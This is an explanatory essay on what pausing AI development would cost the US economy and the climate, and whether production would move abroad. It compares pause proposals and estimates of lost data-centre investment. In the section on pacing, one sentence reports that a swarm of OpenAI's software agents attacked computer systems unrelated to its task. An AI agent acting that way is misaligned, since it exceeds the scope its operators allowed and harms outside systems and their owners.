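# What a pause in AI development would cost the economy and the climate, and whether production would move to lower-cost countries

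## The claim that a pause would be costly, and the terms needed to test it

A pause in AI development is a deliberate, temporary stop or limit on some part of building artificial intelligence. Proposals range from a few months' delay in creating the most capable systems to a national ban on new data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI depends on. The idea became widely known in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. By 2026 it had entered everyday American politics. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called for a federal moratorium, and in July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, halted permits for new large data centres for up to a year. Lawmakers in at least 11 states have proposed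 moratoria, according to *Democracy vs. data centers* by the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang.

Opponents of a pause in AI development argue that it would cost too much. They often present three claims as one, though each needs different evidence: that a pause would shrink the economy, that it would slow action on climate change, and that it would move industries to countries where production is cheaper.

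### How opponents of a pause make the case

The economic claim starts from the large sums companies are spending on data centres. This is capital spending, meaning money that firms put into long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. If it stops, builders and equipment makers lose orders. Households that own AI shares may feel poorer and spend less, and any productivity gains from better AI arrive later.

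Adam Thierer, a researcher at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a version of this claim in *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* (2026). He predicted "lost investment, fewer jobs, diminished tax revenues, and potentially forgone life-saving innovations". He compared the data-centre boom to a huge private stimulus programme, and cited a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis finding that AI-related investment contributed more to growth in 2025 than information technology did in the dot-com boom.

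Business groups have used stronger language. Replying to Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, Megan Mauro of the Texas Association of Business wrote that a moratorium "would destroy U.S. innovation" and give China and other rivals a strategic advantage. Mauro also argued that electricity, computers and the internet each eliminated some kinds of work and then created larger industries, so a country that delays the disruption also delays the expansion.

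The climate claim appears in the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, which Thierer wrote in 2023 with Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute and Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution. All three had just served on a US Chamber of Commerce commission on AI. Much of their case concerns medicine. Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic had told them about AI that detects strokes, heart attacks and cancers early, and about new treatments for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. The three wrote that "pausing AI might mean delaying and foregoing these advances."

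Orrell, Thierer and Meserole then applied the same reasoning to energy, whose cost they called arguably the most important constraint on human flourishing. They wrote that AI already makes existing nuclear reactors more efficient and that operators will need it to control fusion reactors. They also called it "critical to improving carbon sequestration technology", meaning methods of capturing and storing carbon dioxide, and to forecasting climate impacts. The strongest version of the argument also relies on the fact that carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere. If clean technology arrives two years late, the extra emissions from those two years go on warming the planet long afterwards. Orrell, Thierer and Meserole did not estimate the length of the delay. They did acknowledge that many of these breakthroughs will take years to develop and adopt, so it is unclear how much a short pause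 at the start would lengthen the whole wait.

The claim about lost industries assumes that investment can move. A company that cannot build in one country can build in another, and once a factory, its suppliers and its engineers have settled somewhere, they may not come back. "Investment moves elsewhere," Mauro wrote, pointing to China's electricity grid, the largest in the world. Zhang, who doubts the conclusion, reports that technology executives expect China to benefit from lower energy costs and looser regulation. The Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* describes a hypothetical case in which a planned cluster of chip factories leaves a Midwestern town for Malaysia after a fight over a local moratorium, taking thousands of jobs with it. Thierer pointed instead to New York's ban on fracking, arguing that it left residents poorer and more dependent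 on their neighbours for energy.

Politicians tend to combine the claim that a pause would be costly with a separate worry about who leads in AI. In the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, Qi reported House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium on AI development (*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026). *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground* (Bennett, 2026) quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright calling New York's halt "backwards" and Senator John Fetterman warning that "China wins". As a precedent, Orrell, Thierer and Meserole pointed to the Soviet Union, which ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with its own programme.

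However, where a factory is located is a separate question from whose AI is best. An American company could build its data centres in Malaysia and keep its lead, and a Chinese laboratory could overtake American ones without any American plant moving.

The three claims also interact, and sometimes a larger loss under one means a smaller loss under another. If the United States stops building data centres and other countries build all of them instead, America loses the construction work but the world as a whole loses very little. If nobody else builds them, the world loses more and no competitor gains. The effect on emissions depends on which power stations supply the replacement sites. An estimate that adds the largest possible loss under each heading can therefore combine losses that could not occur together.

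### The case on the other side

People who support a pause, or who doubt the warnings about its cost, make three kinds of reply. Some say the costs would be smaller than claimed. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton noted that AI investment continues to contribute heavily to American growth, but that the net contribution is more modest because much of the money buys imported goods. Hamilton was not writing about a pause, but his point applies to one, because a country that stops buying foreign equipment loses less output than the drop in spending suggests.

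Some of the spending may also end without a pause. Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics, interviewed for CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*, calculated that if spending continued at its current pace, AI companies would need to earn about $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s. He thought that very unlikely and expected data-centre construction to slow.

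Zhang argues that delay can be useful. Local opposition forces developers to say early who will use a facility and whether demand will last, which can help prevent a bubble. Zhang cites China as a warning. Its government steered data centres towards the western provinces, where land and energy are cheap, and local governments competed with subsidies. Many of the resulting facilities run well below capacity. On this view, a pause can save money that developers would otherwise waste.

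A pause would also postpone or prevent some of the harms that AI itself causes. Residents near proposed data centres worry about electricity bills, water and noise, and Zhang cites a Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed AI data centres in their own communities. Zhang adds that faster adoption can displace workers and widen inequality before institutions have time to adapt. Sanders calls AI an "imminent existential threat", and someone who agrees may consider a pause worth a large economic loss.

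Mauro dismisses the existential threat as speculation and disputes the complaint about water, noting that data centres accounted for less than 0.5% of Texas's water use in 2025. Zhang concedes that the pendulum could swing too far.

### Training a model and running it

Much of the disagreement depends on which activity a pause would stop. A modern AI model is a computer program built around a vast collection of numbers, which are adjusted during training. In the first and usually largest stage of training, computers process enormous quantities of text, repeatedly predicting what comes next, measuring the error and adjusting the numbers slightly to improve the predictions. This often takes months. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and complete tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

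After a model is trained, computers combine each question a user asks with the numbers set during training to calculate an answer, a process called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the computing power that comes mostly from specialised chips.

A company pays the large cost of training a model before it can sell the model, while each use costs a little and brings in revenue. A company that stops training can still sell its existing models and can move some of its chips to running them. If it cannot add data centres, it may eventually run short of compute for both training and running models.

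Training is also easier to relocate than serving users, at least physically. Zhang argues that companies can shift only part of their computing to remote places, because chatbots and financial services need quick responses. In training, no customer is waiting for a response. *The gridlock of growth*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, describes how China sends training work to distant provinces with plentiful energy. It also notes that frontier models need campuses drawing gigawatts of electricity. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large power station.

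A data centre houses racks of computers and the power supplies, cooling and network connections that keep them working. Thierer points out that every smartphone, streaming service and website depends on data centres. A ban on building new ones could therefore affect much more than AI, depending on how legislators draft it.

### GDP and the no-pause path

Economists usually measure the size of an economy by gross domestic product, or GDP. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)* gives the official US definition, which is the market value of the goods and services that workers and property in the United States produce. Statisticians add consumer spending, investment, government spending and exports, then subtract imports, because the other categories include goods and services made abroad.

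Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre in Ohio, with $60 million going to imported servers and $40 million to American construction and equipment. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $60 million, and GDP rises by $40 million. Cancelling the project would initially reduce GDP by $40 million, not $100 million.

Growth in "real" GDP excludes inflation. American statisticians report quarterly growth at an annual rate, which is how much the economy would grow in a year at the same pace. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts real growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, so output rose by about 1.1% in those three months. Anyone who mistakes the annual rate for the quarterly change can overstate a loss fourfold.

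GDP also leaves out much that both sides care about. It counts the price of a cancer test but not the value of the years the patient gains, and it does not account for a warmer climate or the chance of a catastrophe.

The economic cost of a pause is the gap between output with the pause and output on the no-pause path, an estimate of what would have happened without it. Suppose an economy of $32.2 trillion would have grown by 2.3% in a year, but a pause cuts growth to 1.3%. Output still rises by about $420 billion, so there is no contraction, which is a fall in output from one period to the next. The pause has still cost about $320 billion. A pause would need to have a much bigger effect to shrink the economy than to leave it smaller than it would otherwise have been.

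The assumption about what would have happened without a pause can affect the estimated cost more than anything else in the calculation. If AI capital spending is $800 billion this year and a pause leaves it at $600 billion next year, a before-and-after comparison gives a loss of $200 billion. But if spending would have risen to $1 trillion without the pause, the loss is $400 billion. If it would have fallen by a tenth anyway, to $720 billion, the loss is $120 billion.

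Late 2026 is a difficult time to draw such a path. The Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) reports that business investment and consumer spending were strong in the third quarter, and that the upward revisions to both were mostly related to AI. It also describes an AI-led fall in share prices and growing doubts about funding. If a pause began in those conditions, people would blame it for some losses that would have happened anyway.

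Research and chip-making might continue during a pause, and progress might be faster than usual afterwards. That would close some or all of the gap with a world that had not paused, so a two-year pause need not cause a permanent two-year delay.

### Figures that the calculations share

*National Debt Surpasses 100% of GDP* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that federal debt held by the public was $32.2 trillion at the end of September 2026, or 100.03% of GDP for the fiscal year. GDP over those 12 months was therefore also about $32.2 trillion. The Bureau of Economic Analysis later raised its estimate of third-quarter growth, but this adds only about $12 billion to the yearly total.

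The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lists a US population of 342.9 million, which puts GDP at roughly $94,000 per person. That fits with the $90,012 for calendar year 2025 in FRED's *Gross domestic product per capita*, given the growth and inflation since. The figure is average output, which is well above what a typical person earns.

For AI, the most useful figure is the capital spending of the hyperscalers, the companies such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft that build the largest data centres. It is a rough measure, because these companies also build outside the United States and spend some of the money on ordinary cloud computing.

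| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US GDP, year to September 2026 | about $32.2 trillion | Derived from Rosenberg and Rainey |
| US GDP per person, same year | about $94,000 | The same figure divided by the IMF population |
| 1% of US GDP | about $322 billion, or $940 per person | Calculated from the rows above |
| Real US growth projected for 2026 | 2.3% | IMF, July 2026 |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending, 2026 | about $800 billion, equal to 2.5% of US GDP | Capital Economics, in CBS News |
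| Hyperscalers' capital spending, 2027 | about $1 trillion expected | Capital Economics, in CBS News |

An estimate of the cost starts by specifying what the pause stops, for how long and in which countries. One can then calculate how much investment would end, and then the further effect of falling share prices and tighter credit. The growth that a pause would delay or destroy has to be calculated separately because it depends on what future AI would have contributed. The estimate of emissions draws on changes in output and electricity use. The next steps are to estimate how much production would move abroad and, separately, whether foreign AI companies would take the lead. One can then weigh the cost against whatever risk the pause would reduce.

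## First decide what the pause stops

In 2026 people used "pause" for both a six-week change to one company's calendar and a plan to hold back superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task) until 2040. No single cost estimate can cover both. Anyone estimating the cost of a pause needs to know which activity it stops, above what threshold, in which countries, for how long, what it still allows and what would end it.

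### How each answer changes the cost

Which activity a pause stops usually matters most. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes limits on what companies put into development, such as compute, from rules that make them test finished models for longer before release. Only the limits on inputs slow the growth of capabilities.

The financial cost also depends on what the pause stops. A company that holds back a finished model has already paid to train it and earns nothing from it until release. A company that postpones training delays that expense but loses sales later. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that this had probably used up much of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

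A rule's threshold determines how many companies it covers and how much it restricts them. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes forecasts and policy proposals about advanced AI, compares several designs. A regulator could make each company spend at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. It could forbid companies to use any model less than about nine months old for AI research. Or it could hire outside assessors to estimate the risk each company creates and keep that risk below a limit. The compute rule takes effect immediately, whatever the models can do. The nine-month rule has little effect while AI contributes little to research, and slows companies more as AI contributes more.

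Whether AI development stops or moves elsewhere depends on which countries the pause covers. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi points out that this objection seems to concern a pause by America, or by Anthropic, that China does not join. Thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party. Cost estimates are also unreliable if they don't specify who would pause.

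A pause's length in months is a poor guide to how much progress it prevents, because the pace of progress changes. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. At that rate, a six-month halt in late 2026 would prevent about as much progress as a year's halt at the earlier pace.

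How a pause ends also matters. If the end date is fixed, a company can keep its engineers, store its chips and reschedule. If the end depends on a condition, such as proof that a system is safe, investors have to guess when it will end, and some will cancel projects they would have kept through a delay of known length.

The activities a pause still allows can matter as much as those it stops. The AI Futures Project's simplest option is a full, temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers, so they would keep earning revenue. The project concedes two gaps. Companies could generate training data early and save it for later, and engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. Both gaps make the pause less effective as a safety measure but also less expensive.

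### What the proposals would stop

Five groups drafted most of the proposals that now shape the debate. The Future of Life Institute organised the letter of March 2023 and a shorter statement in October 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The AI Futures Project set out its "Plan A" in *AI 2040*. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want to halt data-centre construction. The remaining proposals come from inside the industry, from Amodei and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies.

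| Proposal | What stops, and above what threshold | Where | How long, and what ends it | What stays allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All laboratories | At least six months | Existing models and other AI research |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Names no country | Until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | AI below that level |
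| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft, November 2025 | Training runs above a fixed amount of compute, and some research | International, led by the US and China | Until developers can build superintelligence safely | Current AI |
| Plan A, July 2026 | At first, all new training runs; later, models above a rising ceiling | The US and China, then other countries | A couple of years for the full stop; about 2040 for the ceiling | Existing models, and later ones under the ceiling |
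| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium, 2026 | Building new AI data centres | United States | Until Congress passes national safeguards | Existing data centres, including training in them |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet; it requests tools for slowing development | US government, working with others | No date | Everything |
| Amodei's outline for legislation, November 2026 | Using a much more capable new model to improve future ones; models that outrun their safeguards | United States | 60 to 90 days per model, which an agency could extend | Most training, and sales |
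| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | The first stage of training its next model | One company | At least six weeks; Anthropic decides | Research and sales |

Complying with the March 2023 letter would have delayed a handful of training runs. The letter called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, and for governments to step in if companies did not act quickly. No leading laboratory stopped, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched his own AI company in July. A pause might have changed little at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5. It could well have delayed Google's Gemini models, which were already in training and were released that December.

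In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September, Amodei (2026) argues that the 2023 idea of a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their safety to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks today's models give researchers far more to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. So the benefit of a pause, like its cost, depends on when it happens.

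The October 2025 statement would prohibit the development of superintelligence. No company has built one, so a ban that affected nothing else would cost almost nothing at first. The cost would begin as companies came close to building one. In the scenario in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not act. Someone who expects it in 2045 would expect the same ban to cost almost nothing for a long time. In practice, enforcers would have to stop companies some way short of superintelligence, because nobody knows exactly what a training run will produce. The larger this safety margin, the more useful AI the ban would also prevent.

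The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement sets such a margin by capping training runs at 10²⁴ calculations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at roughly twenty times that. People could keep using current AI, but companies could not train new models of the same size, even if they were no more capable. The drafters acknowledge that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up America's technological lead. They still favour it because they think racing to superintelligence is more dangerous.

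Plan A would delay superintelligence to 2040 through a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports, but it would stop all new training runs for a much shorter time. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029 and the world pauses new training runs, probably by checking that data centres are only running finished models. Training then resumes under rules that make companies share their algorithms. Semafor's *View* puts the pause in development at a couple of years.

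After that, companies train better models up to a ceiling that both countries raise together. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the plan, says companies can sell the new models for business use, and the ceiling stops rising in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. In this scenario, annual GDP growth reaches double and then triple digits. Those growth rates are forecasts about an imagined world, and the AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction of what governments will do. Still, an estimate that counted ten years of lost AI as a cost of Plan A would contradict the plan, because people would be using AI during those years.

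Enforcing the pause would also cost money. Inspectors would trace existing chips and move them to monitored data centres. The AI Futures Project thinks they could trace 98.5% of the chips. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to prepare.

The AI Futures Project compares Plan A with a stricter alternative, Plan S. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft as his example of Plan S. The version the AI Futures Project considers best would stop companies from making frontier models more capable, give the world several years to plan, and then let development resume, although Hardlyworking1 calls Plan S a "complete and permanent pause". The project's main worry about Plan S is that the deal would collapse within a decade or so and restart the race.

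Data-centre moratoriums restrict construction rather than training. Under the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposal, a company could still train the most powerful model in history as long as it used existing buildings. Plan A, by contrast, restricts training and calls for more data centres, partly to give safety researchers more compute. Someone who fears superintelligence could support both plans, but their economic effects would be very different. The cost of a moratorium would also depend on details of its wording, such as whether a company may add a hall to an existing site.

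New York's halt is smaller again, since a developer can look for land in Pennsylvania.

### Pacing, and Anthropic's six-week delay

Several proposals from inside the industry use the word "pacing", meaning that companies keep developing AI but more slowly. The employees' letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as the AI Futures Project quotes it. The only cost of granting that request would be the cost of developing the tools. A government might later use them for an expensive pause, but that would be a separate decision.

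Amodei's September essay was also about pacing, which he said did not mean halting training. He had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development (recursive self-improvement) and because a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to having such evaluators.

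*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) turned this into an outline for American legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. It would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and would let the government block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities.

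Anthropic announced its own steps the same day. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with progress on safety. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. It is holding some newer models back from general release until its filters against misuse improve.

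Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, used the group's model of AI development to estimate the effect of a six-week delay. He found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The delay applies to one stage of training, and Anthropic's researchers carry on with everything else. What they learn in those six weeks can go into the model they start in January. On these figures, treating the delay as six weeks of lost progress would overstate its effect by a factor of 14 to 21.

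The 14-day wait looks smaller than the training delay but has more effect, because it recurs with every new model and takes away the tool that speeds up the research. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait through the whole period of rapid acceleration, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. Lifland assumes that the law starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous, and he stresses that the ranges around these medians are wide.

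Critics on both sides doubt that Anthropic has given up much. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop, compares the company to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85. The blog Tech Trenches complains that no outsider saw the original November date or will see training begin. It adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, and that its commercial products came out on schedule. The blog's author still believes there was some delay, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. But estimating the delay's cost requires an account of what would have happened without it, and here the only source for that is Anthropic's own documents.

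The delay may still matter a good deal to Anthropic. Amodei called it "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If customers leave for a rival with a newer model, Anthropic loses revenue, but the American economy loses very little. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors were unconcerned about the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock at the close.

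### Pricing a training limit as if AI were switched off

The most common mistake in this debate is to count the loss of all AI when a proposal would only stop companies training new models. This can make the estimated loss several times too large. Suppose that the AI already in use adds $300 billion a year to a country's output, and that newer models would raise this to $360 billion next year and $450 billion the year after. The government bans the training of newer models for two years. People would go on using the existing models, so the country would lose only the extra $60 billion and $150 billion that newer ones would have added, or $210 billion in total. Counting the loss of all AI would instead give $360 billion plus $450 billion, or $810 billion. These figures are invented. If models improved faster, the two estimates would be proportionally closer, but the improvement would have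 to be enormous to make them nearly equal.

Orrell, Thierer and Meserole came close to this mistake when they warned that a pause might hold back AI that detects disease early. Programs that read medical scans were far smaller than GPT-4, and the 2023 letter would have let hospitals keep using them and researchers train better ones. Its signatories wrote that they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general.

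The medical argument is stronger when it concerns models that do not exist yet. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that depends on frontier models, a six-month delay in training them could postpone some cures by up to six months, and people would die in the meantime. An estimate for a training pause should include those deaths, but not the value of the scanners already in hospitals.

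Progress also does not fall in proportion to the compute a company gives up. According to ChinaTalk, each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the one before. If each step needs ten times as much, a company that gives up half its training compute falls back by about three-tenths of a step, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3. Giving up nine-tenths sets it back one full step. This calculation leaves out that AI now speeds up its own development, which could make an early loss compound.

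Estimates of a pause's cost can also be too low. Semafor's columnist argues that today's models could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped, but offers no calculation. The column adds that the full benefits would require more data-centre capacity. A limit on training alone would let companies build that capacity, though some are building because they expect better models and might stop. A construction moratorium would prevent that expansion, so even if existing data centres kept working, it would have a cost because they would not have room for all the customers who wanted to use them.

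### Three example pauses

Three simplified pauses cover most of this range: a company delay, an international training cap and a US construction moratorium. They differ in what they stop, where they apply and how long they last.

In the company delay, leading US companies postpone training new frontier models by six months. Everything else continues, including research, work on existing models, sales and the building of data centres already on order. The delay ends on a fixed date and lasts as long as the minimum pause in the 2023 letter, but it applies only to the American leaders. It is like Anthropic's delay but roughly four times as long, and competitors take part, so customers have fewer places to go for a newer model. The companies could arrange it themselves, though Amodei warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

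The international training cap is a verified two-year ban on training models beyond today's frontier, meaning the most capable models of December 2026. Existing models stay in use, and companies that lag behind may still train up to the frontier. The first stage of Plan A is the nearest real proposal, although Plan A stops all new training runs, including those below the frontier. The cap is milder than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, which has a much lower threshold and no end date. The October 2025 statement shares the cap's aim of holding back the most powerful systems but would allow models well beyond today's. Inspectors have to check compliance in every country with many AI chips, and the cap ends after two years whether or not anyone has solved the safety problems.

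Under the US construction moratorium, the United States stops building new AI data centres for two years, while existing ones keep running. Work stops on half-finished sites as well as planned ones. Owners may replace worn-out or outdated chips in existing buildings, so some equipment orders continue. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposal is the closest match, but it would last until Congress passed safeguards, which could take one year or ten. New York's permit halt is similar but local and shorter. Companies can still train any model and build data centres in other countries.

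## Estimate the investment that would end

Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock, told CNBC on 14 October 2026 that with some sort of moratorium on building data centres in the United States, "we will be in a recession". Asianet Newsable quotes him as explaining that "so much of our economy is based on the build-out of this capex" (capital spending).

A month later, another investor gave Senator Sanders nearly the same warning. Steve Eisman, an earlier guest on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, had left a question for the next guest, asking whether Sanders knew that stopping all AI data centres tomorrow would cause an immediate recession. Sanders replied that the companies "should have thought about that" before investing so heavily, according to Townhall's *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession* (2026), a hostile account on a conservative site. He added that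 the companies' own leaders call the technology potentially very dangerous.

Tangermann (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers*, took the answer to mean that Sanders would accept a recession. That may well be Sanders's view, but he did not endorse the forecast or say how large a loss would be worthwhile. He came closest in a December Senate speech, reported in The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"*, when he said that AI might go well without safeguards from Congress, but "I would rather be safe than sorry."

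Eisman later described his note as a question about stopping data-centre construction. Switching off existing data centres would cost far more, and the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposal would leave them running.

A recession is a broad fall in economic activity that lasts for months. A common rule of thumb is two quarters in a row of falling output. Whether Fink's forecast is right depends on how much output a moratorium would remove, how quickly it would do so, and how much output the economy would otherwise have added.

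### Subtracting imports

Imports do not count towards GDP, so the direct loss depends on how much of a data centre comes from abroad, which is disputed. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman assumes that imports make up 75% of the spending: about 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and only 10% for construction. He thinks the trade data might justify an even higher share. Federal Reserve staff put it at about half, according to *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a summary of their work on the Chinese financial site 金融界. The technology trade group CCIA, in an estimate of what higher taxes on imported equipment would cost, puts the American share at about 65%. Because CCIA has an interest in a high figure, its estimate is useful as an upper bound on that share.

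Imports offset most of the boost that AI-related spending gave to growth in the last three months of 2025. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that this spending added about 0.75 percentage points to annualised growth before subtracting imports and 0.14 points after.

Subtracting imports from the lost investment leaves out the losses that would fall on foreign producers. The United States bought about $90 billion of computer equipment, chips and other electronic components from Taiwan in the first five months of 2026, up from about $20 billion in the same months of 2024, according to Mint's *The AI boom is transforming the American economy beyond recognition*. An American moratorium would hit Taiwanese factories hard. A global estimate should include their lost output, even though a US estimate should exclude it.

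### Where the money and workers would go

Other projects would offset some of the remaining loss by taking up the money and workers. The build-out competes with them for credit, electricians and equipment. Furman calculates that private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, after adjusting for costs, spending on factory construction fell 22%, and spending on offices and on warehouses each fell 13%.

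AI did not cause all of that. Demand for offices, for instance, has been weak since the pandemic. But Furman attributes part of it to AI spending. The economy was already near full employment, with inflation above the Federal Reserve's target, so extra spending on data centres pushes up interest rates, which discourages housebuilding and other investment that depends on borrowing. If the build-out stopped, rates would probably fall. In 2025, Furman guessed very roughly that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have made up for perhaps half of the lost growth (Fortune, 2025).

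In the same interview, Fink pointed to shortages of electricians, plumbers and welders. If those workers are scarce, many who lost data-centre work could find other jobs.

Construction workers could not all move to other projects at once. An electrician can move to a hospital project only after someone has financed the hospital, and interest rate cuts take months to lead to new construction. Replacement spending would therefore offset little of the lost investment in the first quarter or two of a moratorium, and much more by the second year.

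### Why the estimates run from 92% to zero

The best-known figure, also from Furman, is that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of GDP but accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Salon's *The double-edged sword of AI data centers* reports that growth without it was 0.1%. Furman subtracted that category's growth and left everything else unchanged, without allowing for imports or for spending that would have replaced the investment. The category also included ordinary office computers and software. Total growth was low, at a little over 1%, so any given contribution made up a large share of it.

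At the low end, Joseph Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs said AI investment made "basically zero" difference to growth in 2025. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* attributes most of the disagreement to imports, since computer equipment accounts for about three-quarters of a data centre's cost and much of it comes from Asia. Capital Economics' estimate for 2025, reported by CBS News, is between the two at 0.3 percentage points.

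CBS News says that Federal Reserve researchers estimated spending on AI-related equipment at "roughly 20% of U.S. gross domestic product", but it most likely meant 20% of GDP growth. A fifth of GDP would be about $6.4 trillion, eight times what the largest companies are spending. The figure probably comes from a similar calculation by Federal Reserve economists, *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), which covers the same categories as CBS but estimates their contributions to growth. In the data published with the paper, those contributions are 1.01, 0.42, 0.14 and 0.73 percentage points for the four quarters to March 2026, after imports. The average is about 0.58 points, which is 20% of growth if the economy grew at about 2.9% a year over that period.

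The corrected figure still overstates what a construction moratorium would stop, because software contributed 0.33 of the 0.58 points. Data centres, power facilities and computers, less imported computers, added about 0.24 points, which is close to Capital Economics' estimate. The 0.24 figure is imprecise because Soto and colleagues had to use broad categories that include spending unrelated to AI, and they left out communications equipment.

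| Estimate | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 92% of growth, Furman | First half of 2025 | Information-processing equipment and software, before imports |
| "Basically zero", Goldman Sachs | 2025 | AI investment, after imports |
| 0.3 points of growth, Capital Economics | 2025 | AI investment |
| 0.58 points, or about 20% of growth, Soto and colleagues | April 2025 to March 2026 | Software, data centres, power and computers, after imports |
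| Nearly 25% of growth, Oxford Economics | Mid-2026 | AI investment |
| GDP 0.3% larger, Furman | Third quarter of 2026 | Data-centre spending above its earlier trend, after imports and higher interest rates |

Furman's two figures differ so much because the later one rests on a better comparison. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, FRB/US, to compare the economy's actual path with one in which spending on data centres and their equipment stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. Spending was 1.3% of GDP above that trend, but about one percentage point of this went on imports, so GDP was only 0.3% larger. He stresses that this is the result of one model. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* compared spending with an older trend and found GDP 0.2% to 0.3% larger by mid-2025, though it argues that official statistics probably miss some of the investment.

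These shares of growth measure how much the increase in spending added to GDP, so they don't give the cost of a halt, which would remove existing spending as well. If spending rises from $600 billion to $800 billion and half of it goes to domestic production, the rise adds $100 billion to GDP. Stopping all of the spending would subtract $400 billion. Goldman's estimate of zero for 2025 therefore doesn't mean that a moratorium would cost nothing.

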